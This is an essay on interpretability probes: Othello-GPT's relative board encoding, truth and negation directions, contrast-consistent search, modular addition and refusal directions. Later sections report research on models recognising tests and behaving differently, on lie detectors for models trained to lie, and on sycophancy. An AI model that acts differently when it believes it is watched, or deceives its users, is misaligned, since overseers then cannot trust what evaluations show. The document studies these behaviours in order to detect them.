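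How closely a probe's success tracks a model's use of a concept depends heavily on the model and the concept. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested whether the layers with the best probes were also the best places to steer speech-recognition models. The correlation was 0.004 for speakers' sex or gender in one model and 0.64 for age in another. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) could read many variables from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but removing their directions had either weak effects or about the same effect as removing random directions.

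Steering results are imperfect evidence that a model normally uses a direction, because strong steering can activate a pathway that is usually inactive, as the swap in the MLP layer did. A direction that steers well is useful for controlling the model even if the model does not normally use it.

Even a well-designed intervention tests only the properties that the researcher chose in advance. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that causal probing shares this limitation with ordinary probing. Removing the truth direction changed the model's behaviour on 18% of statements, but the experiment does not show what determined its behaviour on the other 82%.

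A successful intervention does not show that a probe detects the concept it is named after. Suppose a "horse" probe actually detects grass, and the network also relies on grass to recognise horses. Removing the probe's direction would make the network worse at recognising horses, and the researcher would conclude that it uses her concept of a horse.

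## Othello-GPT: the board the researchers probed for and the board the network encoded

A board game is easier to study than a photo of a horse, because a short program can work out the position after any sequence of moves, while nobody can list everything in the photo that a network might be using. Researchers have therefore examined Othello-GPT, a small game-playing network, in unusual detail. The first team to probe it described the board as most people would. Their probes were accurate and their interventions succeeded, but they missed a simpler description that fits the network better.

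### The game and the network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

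Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games. Each game was a list of squares, such as D3 or C4, and the network had to predict the next one. A program had picked every move at random from the legal ones, so strategy was irrelevant. The researchers gave the network no information about the board, such as the fact that D3 is next to D4, or about the colours of the discs.

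The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the network was not just memorising games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. They got 27% to 29% wrong on an untrained network, so training the network reduced their error by about 7 percentage points at most. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network.

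The untrained baseline makes this good evidence that the network had learned to track the board. If the nonlinear probes had been working out the position themselves from the moves, they should have done better on the untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

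That would have been a problem for much of interpretability, because concept activation vectors and most steering methods assume that a network encodes a variable along a direction. If even a small network stored a simple board in some other way, these methods might miss a lot in larger networks.

### Probing for mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A disc's label therefore changes after every move unless the disc flips. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of probe at five of the layers.

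| Layer | Linear probe: black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe: black, white, empty | Linear probe: mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 74.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

With the new labels, a linear probe beat the nonlinear one at every layer. The linear colour probe scored slightly lower here than the 77% to 80% it reached in Li and colleagues' tests, but it didn't improve much with depth in either case.

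In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello networks and found the same contrast. In the last layer of their largest network, linear probes scored 74.9% for colour and 99.5% for mine and yours. Their scores for mine and yours match the table almost exactly, but one layer later, so the two papers probably number the layers differently.

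### Why linear probes could not read colour

For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product s·t.

| Whose turn, t | Whose disc, s | Colour, c = s·t |
|---|---|---|
| Black's (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black (+1) |
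| Black's (+1) | Yours (−1) | White (−1) |
| White's (−1) | Mine (+1) | White (−1) |
| White's (−1) | Yours (−1) | Black (+1) |

Suppose a linear probe could recover the colour from s and t, with a weighted sum a·s + b·t + d that is positive for black and negative for white. The two black rows require a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, which add up to 2d > 0. The two white rows require −a + b + d < 0 and a − b + d < 0, which add up to 2d < 0. No value of d satisfies both, so no such probe exists.

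A probe with a suitable cut-off could still get three of the four cases right. However, training maximises the probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels. If the four cases are equally common, it does this by giving s and t zero weight, so the trained probe assigns both labels equal probability in every case.

Guessing accounts for most of the 75%. Empty squares are easy to read, because a square is empty until its name appears in the list of moves and occupied from then on. Nanda and colleagues' probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. In Garg's test games, about 46% of squares were empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score

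0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

It can do slightly better with information about whose turn it is. The player who has just moved has also just flipped some discs, so they tend to have more discs, and their color is the better guess. If this guess were right for 54% of discs, the score would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.54, or about 0.75.

A nonlinear probe can compute the product exactly, because c = |s + t| − 1 when s and t are each +1 or −1. Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value, one active when s + t is positive and the other when it is negative.

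The relative encoding also suits the network's task. If you swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that encodes which discs are "mine" doesn't need to encode which are black. Several of the network's attention heads attend to every other move and so follow one player at a time. In Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers did this.

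### What the two kinds of probe show about the encoding

When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the network may encode the variable nonlinearly, or it may encode simpler variables linearly, which the nonlinear probe then combines. Comparison with the untrained baseline could not distinguish these explanations for Othello-GPT, since training could have produced either encoding.

Li and colleagues were right that no direction gives a disc's colour throughout a game, but whether an encoding counts as linear depends on which variable the researcher probes for. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a network encoded the squared distance linearly, a researcher probing for the distance itself would call the encoding nonlinear.

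A simple way to check for a missing factor like t is to hold it constant. On black's turns alone, t is always +1, so colour and ownership are the same variable and a linear probe can read either. The check requires no new labels, but someone has to suspect that the turn matters.

Garg's floor analysis shows how little the linear colour probe had revealed. The richest set of simple features recorded which player had placed each disc and how long ago, but left out all flips. A nonlinear predictor using only these features scored 0.80, above the linear colour probe's 0.74. Being nonlinear gave it an advantage, but a linear predictor with the same features still scored 0.76. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the headroom. It must have been reading the effects of flips to score that highly.

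Garg's nonlinear colour probe scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. It had far fewer training examples than Li and colleagues' probe, so both figures are probably underestimates. A floor analysis in 2022 would have given researchers reason not to read much into the linear colour probe, but it would not have led them to probe for "mine" and "yours".

### Both encodings passed the intervention test

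Li and colleagues had also tested whether the network used the board it encoded. They chose one square in a position to change, for example from white to black. Then they used gradient descent to adjust the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the square as the new colour, and repeated this in later layers. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

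Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. By the standard used for sentiment in GPT-2, the network encoded the board and used it.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and α sets the strength. The table shows the average number of errors.

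| Change to the board | No edit | Edit using the nonlinear colour probe | Edit using the linear relative probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods flipped discs about equally well, so the success of the colour-based edits did not show that there was a better description. They performed similarly because t, which records whose turn it is, is fixed within any single position. When black is about to move, making a disc black also makes it "mine". The slope of s·t with respect to s is t, so a gradient step towards black can move the activation along the "mine" direction on black's turns and in the opposite direction on white's.

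The linear edit is a stricter test than gradient descent because it adds the same vector for "mine" whichever player is about to move. If the network encodes ownership, a fixed vector for "black" should fail on about half the turns. Gradient descent can find a new direction for each position, so it avoids this problem without anyone noticing.

### How Nanda found the relative encoding

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda says he was suspicious of the original result because it needed such powerful tools. He expected networks to encode useful variables along directions, and thought the nonlinear probe might be computing colour from something simpler, though he didn't know what. He took the successful edits as moderate evidence against his view.

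He began by running the network on two games that differed only in the last move and copying the values of individual units from one run to the other to see which ones changed the prediction. One unit in layer 5, number 1393, had a surprisingly large effect. On odd-numbered moves it responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves it responded when the colours were reversed.

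Someone searching for a unit that detects white on D1 would have found this one inconsistent. Nanda noticed that the colours it detected on D1 and E2 swapped whenever the turn changed, so it was detecting whether one disc belonged to the player about to move and the other to the opponent. He then trained a linear probe using only the positions in which black was about to move. It was nearly perfect, and it also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its outputs for the two colours. He got the main results in about 20 hours.

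A human had to recognise the pattern, though theory helped. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Olah's prediction gave researchers a reason to look for a simpler variable but did not identify one.

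Labels for "mine" and "yours" were as easy to compute from the list of moves as labels for black and white. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of black and white as "projecting our preconceptions" and say the relative encoding seems perfectly sensible in hindsight. People watching a game see black and white discs, but the network predicts moves for both players in turn.

### Flipped discs and endgames

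Even the relative board was an incomplete description of what the network encoded. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 97.1 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed flips and false alarms). When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions mostly shifted to match the board on which that disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

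The researchers had not expected the network to encode which discs a move flips. A programmer would probably use the flips to update the board one move at a time, but an eight-layer transformer cannot repeat that update for up to 60 moves. The first concept list did not include "flipped", and only after adding it and training another probe did the team find that the network encoded it.

They also found that the board does not account for all of the network's predictions. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared first, and this became more common as the game went on. The result was similar when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each legal move possible.

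Late in a game there are few empty squares, and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be good enough. Edits to positions after move 30 reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses the board at this stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several ways of finding legal moves. A researcher who stopped at 99.6% probe accuracy and 0.10 errors could easily have missed the other ways.

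Hazineh and colleagues found a clearer gap between encoding and use in smaller networks. Their smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks fairly well, but editing the encoded board did not change the networks' predictions as expected. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no clear effect in the last two, where probe accuracy was near its peak.

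### Later work on the same network

The 2023 description may not be final either. It uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead give each square s a vector rₛ and each label c a vector f_c. A learned linear map turns the activation h into a matrix B(h), and the probe scores each combination as

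score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B(h) f_c.

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, and edits based on it left almost no errors. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, although the probe's training included no information about which squares were neighbours. Lee and colleagues suggest that the separate directions may be projections of this more structured code.

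The evidence for that is weaker than the accuracy suggests. The new probe has 56,582 parameters and the linear one has 98,304, but the linear probe needs only two directions per square to separate three labels. Without the redundant third direction, it would have 65,536 parameters, so the new probe really saves about 14%. The geometry of the squares is better evidence of shared structure. As with the two earlier descriptions, successful edits cannot show which description is best.

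In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 (2024) studied how the network computes the board and found many independent rules that each cover a small part of it. One unit, for example, appears to detect that someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. They fitted short decision trees to predict each unit's activation from the state of every square in the relative encoding, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. The team then switched off the units associated with one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases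 where that pattern made the move legal, against 0.8% where a different pattern did. The rules therefore capture some of what the network computes, but far from all of it. The units that the trees predicted poorly may follow longer rules, work only in groups or respond to something that was not among the trees' inputs.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, probed for the rules of the game. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell apart moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that only the opponent could make. The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, using changes in how far the activation shifts between one move and the next. This method scored 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Using the latents of a sparse autoencoder raised the score to 0.75, though that was the best of eight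 designs. The detector cannot identify which rule a move has broken.

Huben and colleagues (2024) reported that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an early test. Researchers did not need those features to discover the relative encoding, but the result shows that a method without labels can miss variables that a linear probe recovers almost perfectly.

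## Other cases where the network encoded a different variable

Researchers have also found mismatches like Othello-GPT's in language models, often by building inputs on which the concept they were looking for and a likely alternative have different values.

### Truth and negation

If a language model encodes whether a statement is true, a probe might reveal when the model's output contradicts what it has learned. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on thousands of simple true and false statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The probes also did well on topics missing from their training data.

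In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a 60-layer LLaMA model and then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The last column of the table gives the results after they added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Guessing would score about 50%.

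| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the original, so it would score 17% to 19%. The real probes scored higher than that but lower than guessing would.

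Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let N be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The product P = T·N is +1 if the statement is true once any "not" is removed, and −1 otherwise. If every training statement is affirmative, P and T are identical on the training data, just as "black" and "mine" are identical on black's turns.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found directions for both variables in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked such statements nearly perfectly but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUC close to 0. From the middle layers on, the probes ranked both kinds correctly.

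At layer 7, the direction for P explained about 38% of the variation linked to truth, and the direction for T explained about 10%. The two directions explained equal shares at layer 12, and the direction for T dominated in later layers. The model may first retrieve where Paris is and only then account for the "not".

Layer choice cannot fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers. They also used an older model, nonlinear probes and more varied statements. A score below chance is weak evidence that a network encodes P, since Garg's wording classifier, trained on affirmative statements about cities, classified only 35% of the negated statements correctly.

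### Searching for knowledge without labels

Truth labels have another problem, which is that people can supply them only for statements they can check. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, tries to avoid this. It turns each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and adjusts their activations to hide which ending is which. It then trains a probe p to minimise

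[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. Burns and colleagues argued that few variables other than the model's knowledge would fit this pattern. Their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions fits it perfectly. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

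- for h = 1: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0
- for h = 0: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0.

The loss therefore cannot favour knowledge over any other property. The probe learns whichever property is easiest to read from the activations.

In one experiment, researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS probes did no better than chance on sentiment. Many of them identified the added word perfectly, as did two simpler unsupervised methods. In a more realistic version, the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, and all three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on sentiment labels still worked, so the activations still encoded the sentiment.

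Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe that appears to detect Alice's opinion may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt. An instruction-tuned model showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. When the prompt only implied her opinion, nearly half of the CCS probes followed it, but the other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

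Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on statements paired with their negations. In layer 56, the probe's output averaged 0.99 for the affirmative statements and 0.01 for the negated ones, although only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect "not", which the adjustment was supposed to hide. It was 57% accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

### Truth probes that transfer

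Some truth probes transfer well, including those that Garg compared with wording classifiers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four.

The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophancy, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise preferred another one. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. With the labels in the second case, a probe for literal truth should have an AUC near 0 and a probe for what the user expects should have an AUC near 1, so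 these probes tracked neither consistently.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as narrower ones, and that training on a single domain often fails to find the general ones. This would reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. But as they acknowledge, a linear probe can also add up several narrow directions, so its success does not show that the model has one general truth variable. In a smaller Llama model, steering along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most narrow directions strengthened it. The steering test used only factual questions, which probably favoured the narrow directions.

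Other results from 2026 suggest that varied training data helps. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted only to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an average AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Fitting them to several datasets improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested. But variety may not help with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tried statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57.

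*Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they did not believe what they said. Every detector that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false, so even a perfect truth probe might miss some deception.

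### Adding with angles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed the weights and activations of a small transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 on reaching 113. They found that it turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation, rather than combining digits and carrying as people usually do.

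The same method is easier to follow modulo 10. Give each number n the angle 36° × n, so that ten steps make a full circle. To add 7 and 6, start with their angles, 252° and 216°. A network can store these as cosines and sines, then combine them:

cos(252° + 216°) = (−0.309)(−0.809) − (−0.951)(−0.588) = −0.309

sin(252° + 216°) = (−0.951)(−0.809) + (−0.309)(−0.588) = 0.951.

These are the cosine and sine of 108°, the angle for 3. This is the correct result because 7 + 6 = 13, which is 3 modulo 10, and the network doesn't need to carry to get it.

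To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate c by the cosine of the difference between 108° and 36° × c. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.81, which leaves a small margin. Repeating the calculation with steps of 108° instead of 36° and adding the two scores gives the right answer a total of 2 and every other answer at most 0.5. The trained network likewise combined several frequencies.

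A probe for digits would always be correct here. It could use the weights cos(36° × c) and sin(36° × c) for each digit c and pick the digit with the largest weighted sum. An intervention would seem to confirm the probe's result, because moving the angle for 7 to the angle for 8 raises the answer by 1. But neither test would show that the network adds by rotation. To find that out, a researcher would have to study how the network combines the two numbers, or try an angle that corresponds to no digit. For example, an angle halfway between those for 7 and 8 would give 3 and 4 equal scores in the calculation above, which would not be expected if the network used digits.

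Large language models appear to use a related code for ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes numbers as points on a helix that combines a straight line for size with circles of several periods, including 10 and 100. The researchers fitted a helix to the activations for 80% of the numbers, used it to construct activations for the other 20%, and put these into the model. The constructed activations restored the correct sums better than activations built from the main directions of variation. The helix no longer worked when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, so its success did not come from flexibility alone. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole layer.

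The helix was not enough for other tasks with numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* concludes that the models' representation of numbers has further structure, so the helix is probably incomplete too.

### Harm and refusal

Earlier work had found a direction that controls refusal in chat models, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. On ordinary requests, chat models nearly always refuse when the request is harmful and accept when it is harmless, so the direction would predict both refusal and harmfulness well.

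Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations for these with the activations for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's request, activations for accepted harmful requests tended to be closer to those for refused harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to track harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

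Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not separate the two variables. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

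This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what "refusal" meant in this test, since answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may make the model more likely to produce words it associates with refusing. If "No" is one of these words, the model could answer "No" regardless of what it had computed about harm. The comparison of unsteered activations does not have this problem.

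Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied across categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. A single harmfulness probe may therefore combine several narrower variables, as may a truth probe trained on many datasets.

### Recognising a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in normal use. Researchers can check for this awareness by asking the model or by reading its written reasoning, but the two methods can give conflicting answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the older one. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases,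 compared with 11.0% for the older one.

Probes might detect that a model recognizes a test even when the model does not mention it. Several teams reported success with probes that separate test questions from ordinary requests, but many test questions have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its format using Llama 3.1 8B. She had a language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions, and she used the opening lines of dialogues from another test as casually formatted evaluation prompts. She trained a standard probe on only the first and last rows of the table and a "paired" probe on all four rows.

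| Purpose | Format | Standard probe: "evaluation" | Paired probe: "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's output tracked format almost perfectly. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal tone without changing their layout barely changed it, so layout mattered more than tone.

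Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the context, but it seems more likely that the probe learned to recognise the datasets its prompts came from. It scored 100% on the opening lines of dialogues, which contain little to suggest a test, and its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety tests as an evaluation.

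Some evidence points to more than format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. When they asked the models to classify conversations as tests or ordinary use, the best AUC was 0.714, but it fell to 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts. In a separate experiment, they reworded a set of questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight. One model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet probes trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. These probes were not relying on exact wording, but they could still have been relying on the questions' topics, which rewording leaves unchanged.

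All these experiments label prompts by their source rather than by whether the model recognised them as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then used ten linear probes built on the original model to try to predict the sign from earlier activations. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts and was near chance on two of them.

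Another probe scored 0.931 on one set of prompts but only 0.477 on real users' conversations. The high score means little because every prompt in that set began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973.

The section sign is an imperfect label too. The model used it on 99.7% of questions from a general-knowledge exam but only 5% of prompts from a safety test. The sign mostly followed the cues that made the original model remark on a test question, not those that made the model suspect the user's intentions. It almost disappeared when the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, so it does not depend on format alone. A probe that detects other kinds of recognition could still score poorly against this label. It is unclear whether any current probe detects a model's recognition of a test rather than the features that tests tend to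 share.

### How the mismatches came to light

Most of these studies relied on opposed cases, in which the two variables disagree. Two yes-or-no variables can combine in four ways, and a typical training set contains only the two combinations where they agree. Alice's random opinions and Devbunova's rewritten prompts supplied the other two, while Zhao and colleagues found them among the models' own mistakes. Such tests can be convincing and take little effort, but researchers have to suspect the rival variable before they can run one.

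Testing whether a probe transfers to new data requires less foresight. Ying and colleagues could see that their probes failed on sycophancy without knowing what the probes had learned, but they could not learn what it was from the failure. For modular addition, researchers found the variable by analysing the mechanism, without having a specific alternative in mind, though they still had to recognise the patterns as sines and cosines. Such patterns are much easier to recognise in a small network with a single mathematical task.

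The known mismatches are a biased sample, because researchers could report a different variable only if they could describe it. One of Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes may be an example of the cases that go unreported. In layer 52, it satisfied the CCS loss almost as well as the probes that had learned to detect "not", but its accuracy was 50.2% and it separated negated statements from affirmative ones much less cleanly. It apparently tracked some other property of the statements, which Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify.

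The researchers noticed this only because the probe failed to predict truth. If the unknown property had agreed with truth throughout their data, the probe would have scored well and they would probably have called it a truth probe. We can't tell from the published cases how often such a mismatch goes unnoticed. Failures that people can describe may also be overrepresented in those cases, since a surprising mismatch is easier to publish than another confirmation.

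## How neuroscientists' choice of stimuli shaped what they found

Neuroscientists had this difficulty long before anyone probed an artificial network. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher places an electrode beside it, shows the animal some stimuli, and counts the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that it sends to other cells. If S is the set of stimuli and f(x) is the firing rate for stimulus x, she reports

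preferred stimulus = arg max over x in S of f(x).

Network dissection picks a label in the same way, but uses a fixed set of concepts instead of the stimulus set S. Adding stimuli can only raise the maximum response or leave it unchanged, and that maximum doesn't show how strongly the neuron would respond to something outside the set. Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes a second for spots, 12 for bars and 60 for the outline of a hand. Researchers who tested only spots and bars would label it a bar neuron.

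### Spots, edges and hands

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Hubel (1981) recalls in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that they planned to extend Stephen Kuffler's work on the retina, where cells respond well to small spots of light. Their equipment, built for studying the retina, made bright spots using metal slides with holes in them and dark spots using a glass slide with a black dot glued to it.

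For about a month, Hubel and Wiesel got no response from cortical cells to spots or rings. Then they found a cell that they could record for nine hours. It barely responded for the first three or four hours, then suddenly "went off like a machine gun" as they were inserting a glass slide with a dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of orientations. In Nautilus' *The accident that led to machines that can see*, Wiesel remembers that they could not repeat the response until they thought of changing the angle of the slide.

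The New York Academy of Sciences' *The story of a 25 year collaboration* reports that Hubel and Wiesel began without a hypothesis, and Hubel also stresses how few ideas they had about what cortical cells do. But their slides were designed to produce only spots and rings, so they were in effect testing whether the cortex works like the retina. Lines alone were also too narrow a range of stimuli. Perhaps 10–20% of V1 cells respond best to a line of limited length, and some of these stop responding when the line is very long. Someone who used only long lines would have recorded those cells as unresponsive.

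Charles Gross had a similar experience with the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that monkeys need for recognising objects. His autobiographical chapter, *Charles G. Gross*, describes a first attempt with diffuse light. By averaging 100 or more presentations, his team got responses from about a quarter of the cells. They also tried circles, edges and bars on about 30 cells and got no responses, so they reported no evidence that these cells respond to particular parts of the visual field.

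The team did find such responses in its next study of anaesthetised monkeys. In *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender also describe a neuron that they could not excite with any light stimulus, but that responded vigorously when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts. No simple physical measure explained which cutouts worked best, but the more a cutout looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand, the better it worked. Fingers pointing down had little effect, while fingers pointing up or sideways worked well.

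Of the 128 neurons that responded to dark shapes, about 50 fired most for a rectangle. For the rest, the best stimulus Gross and colleagues could find was more complex. They called their usual stimuli "impoverished" and noticed that the choice of stimuli had also distorted a comparison between two areas. They found more cells that responded to unusual shapes in one area, but they had less reason to try such shapes in the other, where cells were easier to excite with standard slits.

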